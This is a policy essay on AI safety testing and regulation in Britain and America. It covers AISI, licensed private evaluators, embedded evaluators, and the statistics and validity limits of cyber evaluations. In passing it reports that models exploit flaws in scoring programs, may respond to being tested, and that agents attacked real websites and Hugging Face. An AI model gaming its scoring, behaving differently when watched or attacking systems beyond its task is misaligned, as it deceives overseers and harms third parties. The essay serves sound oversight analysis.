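It would also divide the work among three parties. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the resulting rules. Suppose ministers decided that no public model may give an untrained person substantial help in making a nerve agent. AISI would test whether a new model gave such help, and the regulator would delay its release if it did. People who thought the limit was too loose would know to complain to the minister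 rather than the scientists.

Ministers may not want to publish a limit, since doing so makes it easy to blame them when something goes wrong. They have also been slow to legislate. In January 2025 the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities, Narayan replied with the government's usual case for regulating how AI is used instead, according to Parallel Parliament.

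The human rights committee complained that AISI lacks legal power. The government's first response, quoted in MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*, was that Britain has the best-resourced AI security institute in the world, which did not address the complaint. A formal reply was due by 14 November, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed "with no commitments". Privacy International gave evidence to the inquiry and is campaigning for a law.

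Burnham called in November for an international agreement on AI, a "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20 to adopt while Britain chairs it in 2027. AISI will publish proposed international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Commons committee also wants an international agreement but warned that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

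### One body or two

Supporters of a regulator disagree about whether it should do its own testing. The Commons committee would keep AISI separate from the regulator. The campaign group ControlAI would turn AISI into the regulator, inside its present ministry. The human rights committee's single body would also combine the two jobs. Ludlam and colleagues say it could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones. The EU has already given both powers to the AI Office.

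A single body that both tests and regulates can act faster than two separate ones. Suppose testers discover, four days before a release, that a model can write working attacks on the software that controls water pumps. If they work for the regulator, their director can order a delay that afternoon. If they work for a separate institute, they must write up the evidence and persuade the regulator's officials, who may ask for a repeat test, while the developer argues with both organisations. Splitting the work also lets each organisation blame the other when a dangerous model gets through. And it requires two sets of specialists, because the regulator still has to understand the evidence well enough to defend it in court.

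One argument for separating the tester from the regulator is that a regulator's past decisions can bias its tests. A regulator that has delayed a model has a reason to find that the delay was justified, and one that has let a model through has a reason not to look hard for flaws. A separate tester can report that either decision was wrong.

Candour is the other part of the argument, and the main reason for leaving AISI without powers. But separating AISI from the regulator will not help much if AISI passes on everything it learns, because developers will soon treat the two as one organisation. American aviation deals with a similar problem by having pilots report their mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. Removing names would hide little in AI, where only a few companies build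 the most advanced models, so a law would have to limit what AISI could pass on.

One workable rule would let AISI share its exploratory findings only with the developer while they fix the flaws, but require it to tell the regulator immediately about any result that crosses a limit set by ministers. Developers would still be guarded about the most serious dangers, so the regulator would have to rely on compulsory access, incident reports and whistleblowers to learn about them. The loss of candour may be smaller than defenders of the voluntary system fear, because developers already withhold their training methods from AISI even though it has no power to punish them.

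On balance, a separate tester and regulator suit Britain, which already has a skilled tester in AISI, with working relationships to protect. The regulator should be able to order a short emergency delay to a release based on AISI's provisional findings. Otherwise, the handover from AISI to the regulator could take longer than the time left before release. A country with only twenty people able to test an advanced model would probably do better to keep them in one body.

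### Approval before sale

The human rights committee has called for prior approval, which goes further than a power to require tests. Under the EU's rules, a developer can release a general-purpose model unless the Commission intervenes, whereas an approval system would make the developer wait for the regulator's permission. Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to the drug industry, which also does great good and can do great damage. "We would not dream of not having a specific medicines regulator", she said, according to Computer Weekly.

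A drug company usually runs its own trials, after getting permission to give the drug to human volunteers, and submits the results to the medicines regulator. The regulator examines the evidence, often over many months, and approves the drug for particular conditions. It continues to collect reports of side effects once the drug is on sale. An AI regulator could borrow the central principle that a company has to produce convincing evidence of safety before it can sell a product. It could also control trials, because an AI system can do harm well before anyone sells it, as when AISI's own test agents attacked real websites.

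The comparison weakens once the product is on sale. A drug approved this year will contain the same chemical next year, but developers keep updating their models. Ludlam and colleagues note that AI never reaches the market in a final version. The Commons committee proposes reassessing a model after any material change, which leaves the regulator to decide what counts as material. If every small update needs approval, useful fixes will be delayed, but if few do, a model may end up very different from the version that passed.

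A drug trial also tests something narrow, such as whether a tablet lowers blood pressure in adults without causing too many strokes. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test. Some of its worst effects would come from people who are trying to do harm and will change their methods when a safeguard blocks them, and testers cannot recruit a representative sample of those people.

AI models are also harder to recall than drugs. A manufacturer can take a bad batch of tablets off pharmacy shelves, but nobody can retrieve an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. This supports more checking before release, at least for open-weight models.

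Delay would also do harm. LBC reported that an Anthropic executive told MPs the company's Mythos model had been finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. A regulator that delayed the release of such a model would keep it from criminals, but also from hospitals and banks trying to repair their systems before criminals attack. It could reduce this harm by approving a limited release to defenders, and by requiring approval only for the few models with the most dangerous abilities.

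Neither step would settle how much evidence is enough. Medicines regulators can refuse a drug until the company has done a better trial, because everyone broadly agrees on what a good trial looks like. AI developers and governments have no comparable agreement on how to show that a model is safe. A regulator with a duty to approve models would therefore have to reject models that nobody knows how to prove safe, or knowingly approve them on weak evidence. The EU avoids this choice by letting developers sell models without prior approval, but it may then have to recall a model that people have already copied.

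## The case for private evaluators under public supervision

Institutes like AISI and regulators like the AI Office need public employees who can test advanced models. Few people can, and AI companies can pay them far more than governments do. Supporters of private evaluators would leave most of the testing to firms that can pay market wages. A small public body would license those firms and inspect their work.

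Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made the general argument in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the outcomes they want, and companies would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find better ways of achieving those outcomes. For example, to check that a model gives no help with nerve agents, one evaluator might have chemists question it, and another might use software to send it thousands of requests. If the software finds more weaknesses, rival evaluators have a reason to copy it, whereas a ministry with a single official method might be slow to change.

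Private firms can also grow when there is more to test. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, a combined average of at least $400 million a year, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). By comparison, FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million a year for the whole of CAISI.

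Miles Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers have legitimate reasons to keep some safety details confidential, but that an outside auditor with deep access can check their claims without publishing those details. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives a similar reason for admitting evaluators. This is a good argument for outside checks, but unlike the arguments from wages, competition and growth, it does not favour private firms in particular, because AISI can keep secrets too.

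Fathom, an American organisation that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), sponsored California's new law on them, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The idea seems popular. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a Fathom survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. It also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% wanted compulsory independent safety standards for developers, even if AI development slowed. Quinnipiac has less at stake than Fathom, but people can want independent standards without caring whether a private firm or a ministry checks compliance.

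### How a scheme would work

California's law, SB 813, covers some of the steps in an IVO scheme. Kalkar and colleagues, who favour IVOs but criticise the current laws, have developed a fuller design. A hypothetical small firm that specialises in testing whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks can serve as an example.

The firm first applies to a public authority for official designation as an IVO. The law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the firm to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The state's Government Operations Agency must consider the firm's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each designation to a particular kind of work, so that a firm approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms would need further approval to assess the risk of cyberattacks.

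Kalkar and colleagues want a separate administrator to assign an evaluator to each developer by choosing among competing bids, and to pay the winner from a common fund. The developer could object that the evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick the one it expected to be most lenient. SB 813, by contrast, lets developers choose and pay their own evaluators, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

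Before testing, the firm would request access in writing, stating the question it wants to answer, the version of the model, its methods and the evidence it needs. The authority would judge whether the request was proportionate. A developer that refused to hand something over would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator could make a binding decision. If important evidence was still missing at the end, the firm could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not get a pass by withholding records.

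The firm's finding would apply only to the version and uses it had tested. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the developer respond to the finding and fix any faults before the firm tests again. The developer and the authority would receive the full report, and the public would get a short statement of what the firm tested, the overall result and its limits. Regulators, courts or insurers would decide how to act on the finding.

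The authority would also review some of the firm's evaluations at random, along with those that mattered most and those that had drawn credible complaints. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does something similar with the auditors of American public companies. The authority could accept an evaluation, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. If a conclusion was unsupported, the firm would have to redo the analysis or test again at its own expense.

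After serious or repeated failures, the firm could not take new work and might lose its designation. SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and to consider ignored standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on its competence. The list does not include missing a danger, so a firm that carefully followed a weak standard and overlooked a serious flaw might keep its designation. The quality of the standards therefore matters a great deal.

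### What the laws compel

Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, California will license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to evaluate AI systems, but the law expressly does not require any developer to undergo an audit or engage an IVO. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules, so the first IVOs may be designated after that date. Each IVO must then report annually on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding, but the law does not require the report to include its findings about any AI system.

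Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to take part. Under one version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. The legislature dropped this presumption, and under the final law an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. The software industry group BSA welcomed late amendments that removed a proposed AI safety commission and provisions for the state to develop minimum standards, but it still called a state framework for IVOs premature.

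Illinois has done the reverse. From 2028, its law, SB 315, requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) to undergo an annual audit of catastrophic risks. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law does not specify who will license them. The table is based on their survey of the laws, except for the SB 813 entry, which is based on the statute.

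| Law or bill | Status in October 2026 | Must developers undergo an outside check? | Who approves the evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | No; it concerns auditors | Same agency keeps a register, due by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Yes, large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Not specified |
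| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted | No; voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Audits of frontier models twice a year | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress | Yes, very large frontier developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

Accounts of California's AB 1405 differ on whether auditors must register. Kalkar and colleagues read it as requiring them to, while the legislative digest published by CalMatters describes a register "allowing" auditors to sign up. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a 2025 version that would have made auditors enrol before carrying out any audit required by state law. Even a compulsory register would mainly let the public see who the auditors are, and would not force developers to hire one.

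Connecticut's pilot offers developers a modest reward for volunteering. A company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in a civil case. This may attract companies that worry about lawsuits, but companies with the most to hide can choose not to take part.

The FRONTIER AI Act comes closest to the full scheme because it would combine licensed evaluators with compulsory assessments. CAISI would develop the evaluation standards, and its parent department would issue the licences. The Great American AI Act would make CAISI itself the main licensing authority. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, so a careless evaluator would risk little beyond losing its licence. Because the draft would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, it might displace the Illinois audits. Congress had passed neither proposal by October 2026, so no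 American law yet requires developers to use an evaluator licensed by a public body.

### Evaluators whom developers choose

Anthropic and OpenAI have not waited for these laws. In September 2026 they promised to bring in "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. These evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and question staff. Testers who see only a nearly finished model miss most of this.

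Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the companies announced a joint business group built around Anthropic's Claude models and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them (Anthropic, 2025).

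On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. One of their minimum conditions was that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture appears not to meet this condition. Faculty's staff may do excellent work, but a damaging report could jeopardize a business relationship worth far more to Accenture than one evaluation.

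METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has fewer commercial ties and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

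Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, an arrangement that resembles a licensing system run by the company being evaluated. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact parts of their reports. The top tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

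In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview and may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI and its assessors disclosed most of these limits in their own announcements.

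The White House accord of September 2026 extends the practice to more companies, but its promise of outside audits is voluntary, and developers can limit or skip them. Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation. A developer could keep its promise by hiring METR or a much less demanding firm, and the public might struggle to tell the difference.

### The fight over publication

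Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

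Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

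Both companies worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which might discourage their colleagues from speaking frankly. Another would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would weaken the case for private evaluators, since a firm that must keep a separate team for each developer will find it harder to compare developers or expand quickly.

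A developer can remove much of the evidence from an evaluator's report while leaving the conclusions intact. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The project began before the embedded arrangement. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

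Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious reason, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Readers cannot tell how much each consideration shaped a particular redaction, because they cannot see what Anthropic removed.

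A public supervisor could read the full report under a duty of secrecy and check whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusions. It could also rule on whether a redaction was justified. METR can publicly object to a redaction in its embedded work, but it cannot overrule one.

### Mandates ahead of institutions

Kalkar and colleagues argue that laws and company promises are developing faster than the institutions needed to make them work. Nobody certifies AI evaluators, and there are no agreed criteria for certifying them. Testers lack validated methods for many of the questions they face. The few qualified evaluators often move in the same professional and social circles as the developers' employees and hold similar views about which risks matter. A panel of such people could agree and still overlook the same problem.

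They also object that most of the laws concentrate on frontier models and catastrophic risks. A model that poses little danger when drafting emails may produce unfair results when an employer uses it to screen job applicants. By their account, Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that would let the government act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most harm from AI would fall far below that level.

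The authors have an interest here, since they work in AI evaluation and two of them run a programme that tests AI in everyday use. Their two complaints also conflict, because if qualified evaluators are scarce, extending compulsory checks to hospitals, schools and employers will make the shortage worse. They would limit demand by requiring an IVO only where a use is risky and existing oversight is inadequate. Even so, a country short of evaluators would have to set priorities, and severe risks from a few models are a reasonable place to start.

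The supporters' best reply is that the timetable leaves room for methods to improve. California has until 2028 to write its criteria and must revise them as methods improve, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. Firms are unlikely to train evaluators, and universities are unlikely to develop courses for them, unless they expect demand for evaluators. Waiting for settled methods could take a long time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on how best to estimate the risks from advanced AI, although regulators already expect developers to assess them. During that wait, developers would keep choosing evaluators on their own terms.

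The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Kalkar and colleagues would also introduce the requirements in stages. An authority can already check whether a firm has skilled staff, keeps good records and has declared its conflicts of interest. It can require particular methods later, once researchers have shown that they work. On this view, California's cautious start is defensible, if weak. Illinois is taking a greater risk, because developers there will have to produce an audit in 2028 even if no one has worked out how to judge an audit's quality.

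### What the public body must be able to test itself

A government that licenses private firms to test AI systems still needs technical staff of its own. Lawyers and accountants could check for conflicts of interest and missing records, but they would struggle to judge whether an evaluation was any good. Suppose one licensed firm reports that a model completes 10% of a set of cyberattacks, and another reports 60%. The second firm may have allowed more attempts, supplied better tools or set easier tasks. The supervisor has to know which, and the surest way to find out is to run some of the tests itself.

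When evaluators compete, a firm that finds more dangers will gain work only if someone can tell its better method from a rival's lenient one. Developers often can, but they may prefer the lenient firm.

Kalkar and colleagues disagree. They say the body that licenses IVOs should not conduct evaluations, because that would create conflicts of interest. They would give disputed findings to a panel of other IVOs and have research or measurement institutes, such as NIST, study whether the methods work. An authority that ran its own evaluations might indeed favour firms that used its methods. But a panel drawn from the same small profession may miss the same errors as the IVO it is reviewing. A government could deal with both problems by keeping the testers in an institute like AISI or CAISI and having them advise a separate licensing authority.

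Those testers would need to repeat parts of a licensed firm's work on the same version of the model, and they would need the firm's full records. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. A supervisor that read only their report could not tell what the agents had missed. It would need people to read a sample of the original logs.

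The public body should also keep in-house any test that depends on classified knowledge. It needs some testing capacity for emergencies, when there may be no time to assign a private firm or settle a dispute over access. And it has to try licensed firms' new methods on current models before accepting them.

The public body doesn't need to test every model to do this, so it could be smaller than an institute that did all the testing. But its testers do need regular access to the newest models, and they don't get it when a private evaluator holds a licence or has a desk inside Anthropic. A law that sets up private evaluators should therefore also require developers to give the public body's testers access.

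## What a test can establish without a theory of how AI works

When one evaluator reports that a model completes 10% of a set of cyberattacks and another reports 60%, a public body with its own testers can find out why the results differ. It still has to decide what either figure implies about the model outside the test, and people who study AI risk disagree about how much anyone can safely infer.

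Sceptics say that without a theory of how a model works, a test shows only what happened in the test. They contrast AI with nuclear power. Jackson and colleagues trace modern risk assessment to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its analysts started from a disaster such as core damage and worked back through the equipment failures and human errors that could cause it. They estimated the probability of each failure and combined these probabilities into an estimate for the whole reactor. They could do this because engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything. A tester who doesn't know why a model refused 300 dangerous requests can't tell what change of wording would make it accept the next one.

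The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that even the abilities governments worry about most, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, "lack agreed evaluation methods". It criticises a proposed American AI governance framework for relying on CAISI to develop these methods later, together with the companies CAISI would be measuring.

The opposing view is that useful measurement has often come before theory. People relied on thermometers long before anyone could say what temperature was, and doctors prescribed some medicines based on trials before anyone knew how they worked.

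### Thermometers and medicines

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes a circular problem that early thermometer makers faced. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the true temperature, which they could only learn from a thermometer. The boiling point of water, which they used to mark their scales, was also unreliable. The Swiss natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc removed the dissolved air from water and heated it to about 112°C before it boiled.

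Experimenters found ways to check thermometers without a theory of heat. They found that the steam above boiling water had a steadier temperature than the water itself, so they used the steam to mark the boiling point on the scale. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers gave nearly the same readings even when he varied the density of the air. Regnault could therefore reject the mercury thermometers as a standard without knowing the true temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out a theoretical definition of temperature only afterwards, relying on measurements like Regnault's.

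A testing body can copy Regnault's method. If AISI and CAISI test the same version of a model on the same tasks and get very different scores, at least one of their procedures is unreliable. They can discover this without knowing how the model works.

But agreement between two institutes would prove less than agreement between two air thermometers, because developers replace their models every few months, while water behaves the same way every year. "Ability to carry out cyberattacks" also may not be a single quantity, as temperature turned out to be. Testers often rank tasks by how long a human expert needs, but the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that this is only a rough guide, because models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find difficult. Two institutes could therefore agree on a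 score and still be wrong about how the model would perform on a different kind of attack.

Medicine is a closer precedent, because officials had to make decisions about safety. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, after trials showed that it worked. Researchers still debate how it steadies a patient's mood. A controlled trial can show that a drug works without anyone knowing how, because it compares similar groups, only one of which receives the drug. If researchers assign enough patients at random, the groups will differ little in other ways, including ways nobody has thought of, so the drug is the most likely explanation for any large difference in their health.

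AI testers can use the same kind of trial to measure uplift without knowing how a model produces its advice. They could give half of a group of chemistry students access to the model, give the other half only web search, and compare how far each half gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous synthesis.

Drug regulators, however, have always had some theory to work with. They may not know how lithium acts on the brain, but they know a great deal about kidneys, doses and poisons, so they know which side effects to look for and which patients to exclude. AI testers have much less background knowledge of this kind. An AI model can also respond to being tested, which a pill can't do. Patients can respond to knowing they are in a trial, which is why researchers try to hide who is getting the drug.

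Sceptics are right that a score doesn't automatically carry over to new conditions, but tests are still useful because many decisions depend on a narrow fact that a test can establish. If a bank learns that a model has broken into a network with weak security, it has a good reason to strengthen its own security, whatever the explanation for the model's success.

### Showing that a model can, and that it cannot

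A model that takes over a simulated network once has shown that it can take over that network. Failures, however many, can't fully establish that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or a badly worded instruction.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how quickly a reported failure can become out of date. One of AISI's two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps, is Cooling Tower, which concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model could not complete Cooling Tower. It cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, since it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. Anthropic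 then gave AISI a later version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. An official who had told power companies in April that Mythos could not carry out such an attack would soon have had to correct the advice.

Sometimes a model fails a task only because of a limit set by the test. The AI Security Institute capped one set of tests at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks every time. When the institute removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth on every attempt. On the cyber ranges, where the cap was 100 million tokens, Mythos was still improving as it approached the cap, so a higher one would probably have raised its score.

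A reported success can also be wrong, because the answer may have leaked into the model's training data or the model may have exploited a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Testers can usually check for this by reading the logs and repeating the run. They have no similar way to confirm that a failure means the model is unable to do the task, because they cannot try every prompt and tool that someone else might use.

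The best argument that a model cannot do something is that it fails by a wide margin. According to the AI Security Institute, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks two years before the Mythos tests. Testers could reasonably say that none of those models would take over a company's network, since better prompting was unlikely to close so large a gap. Mythos completes 73% of expert-level tasks in the institute's suite, so testers can no longer make that argument about cyberattacks. As models improve, the argument will stop working in other fields too, starting with the models that governments most want to know about.

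### The arithmetic of clean runs

Developers and officials often want to know how rarely a model does something harmful. Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never helps with a dangerous request. They can put an upper limit on how often the model would help with such requests, but they can't conclude that it never will.

If the model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would make such a clean record unlikely, so they can rule it out with 95% confidence. For large *n* the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Medical statisticians call this the "rule of three". James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article with the apt title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything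 All Right?*

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this would allow per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A claim that a model fails "less than 1% of the time" needs about 300 clean runs. If one of the 300 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%. Testers should decide the number of runs in advance, because otherwise they may be tempted to stop while the record is clean or continue until it looks better.

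The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred questions written by the same chemist may all miss the same weakness. Even 300 varied questions from ordinary customers reveal little about how the system would respond to a criminal, who searches for the wording most likely to work and repeats it. A failure rate that is low enough for ordinary customers may offer little protection against an attacker who uses a script to keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

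### Ten attempts at a network

AISI's other cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first survey of the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in three out of ten attempts, and the newer checkpoint in six out of ten.

The older checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives a standard 95% interval for its underlying success rate of about 7% to 65%. The newer one succeeded in six of ten, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap so much that the newer checkpoint's true rate might be no higher than the older one's.

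The newer checkpoint's success rate was 30 percentage points higher than the older one's, but a reasonable 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 points in the older checkpoint's favour to 60 points in the newer one's. If the two were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At up to 100 million tokens an attempt, that could take over 4 billion tokens per checkpoint.

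It would therefore be a mistake to report that Anthropic had doubled the model's success rate. The AI Security Institute also found that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which makes it more likely that the newer version really is better but doesn't show by how much.

Testers can learn more from the same ten attempts by counting the steps a model completes, so that an attempt that ends at step 31 counts for more than one that ends at step 2. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, averaged 16. Step counts still need careful interpretation, because the steps are not equally hard and an attempt that stalls on one step doesn't show whether the model could do the next.

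For some decisions, the size of the improvement hardly matters. A company with a network as weak as the simulated one should fix it whether the improvement is large or small, because both checkpoints can complete the attack. Even if the older one's true success rate were only 7%, the bottom of its interval, it would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 independent attempts.

A company with better security can conclude much less from these tests. AISI's ranges have no human defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model starts with access to the network. The statistical intervals describe only how much the result might change if AISI repeated the same attack on the same network, so even a thousand attempts would not show how Mythos would do against a bank with a competent security team.

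Comparisons between companies can also depend on which checkpoint of a model was tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that Mythos Preview was no great leap, because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first Mythos checkpoint and half as many as the second. A result attributed only to "Mythos Preview" could therefore support either side of the argument.

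### What weakens a score

More runs help only if each run measures the right thing, which depends first on the scoring rule. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given rate, often half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR calculated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules, and cautioned that the figures were not robust.

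The same test runs can produce different scores depending on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model does 60 out of 100 tasks properly, passes another 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and fails the rest. It scores 80% if the testers count the 20 as successes, 60% if they count them as failures, and 75% if they discard them. A tester who wants to know whether the model gets work done honestly should use the 60% figure, but one who fears that it will find unexpected ways around restrictions should be most interested in the 20 tasks it cheated on.

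A test's tasks may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, asks models to fix real software bugs and checks their work with automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes them look better than they are. The two errors do not necessarily cancel out.

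In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of them. Mathematicians had written and reviewed the problems, and mathematics has unusually clear right answers. A testing body should expect at least as much trouble with questions about biology or hacking, where experts may disagree about the answer.

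A test without errors may still measure the wrong thing. A multiple-choice chemistry exam, for example, measures whether a model can pick the right answer, not whether a beginner following the model's advice would notice that a reaction was overheating, which could matter more to a government worried about chemical weapons. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures, and found weaknesses throughout the field. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models.

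Benchmarks also wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple equation:

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

Bias covers errors that push scores in one direction, such as those caused by a model memorising the answers. The last error term grows as the benchmark becomes less valid. In the paper's model, a question is most informative when it is about as hard as the best current systems can manage, and less informative if developers or their AI models have already seen it. A fixed set of questions therefore becomes less useful as AI models improve, even if the questions stay the same and the scores are calculated correctly.

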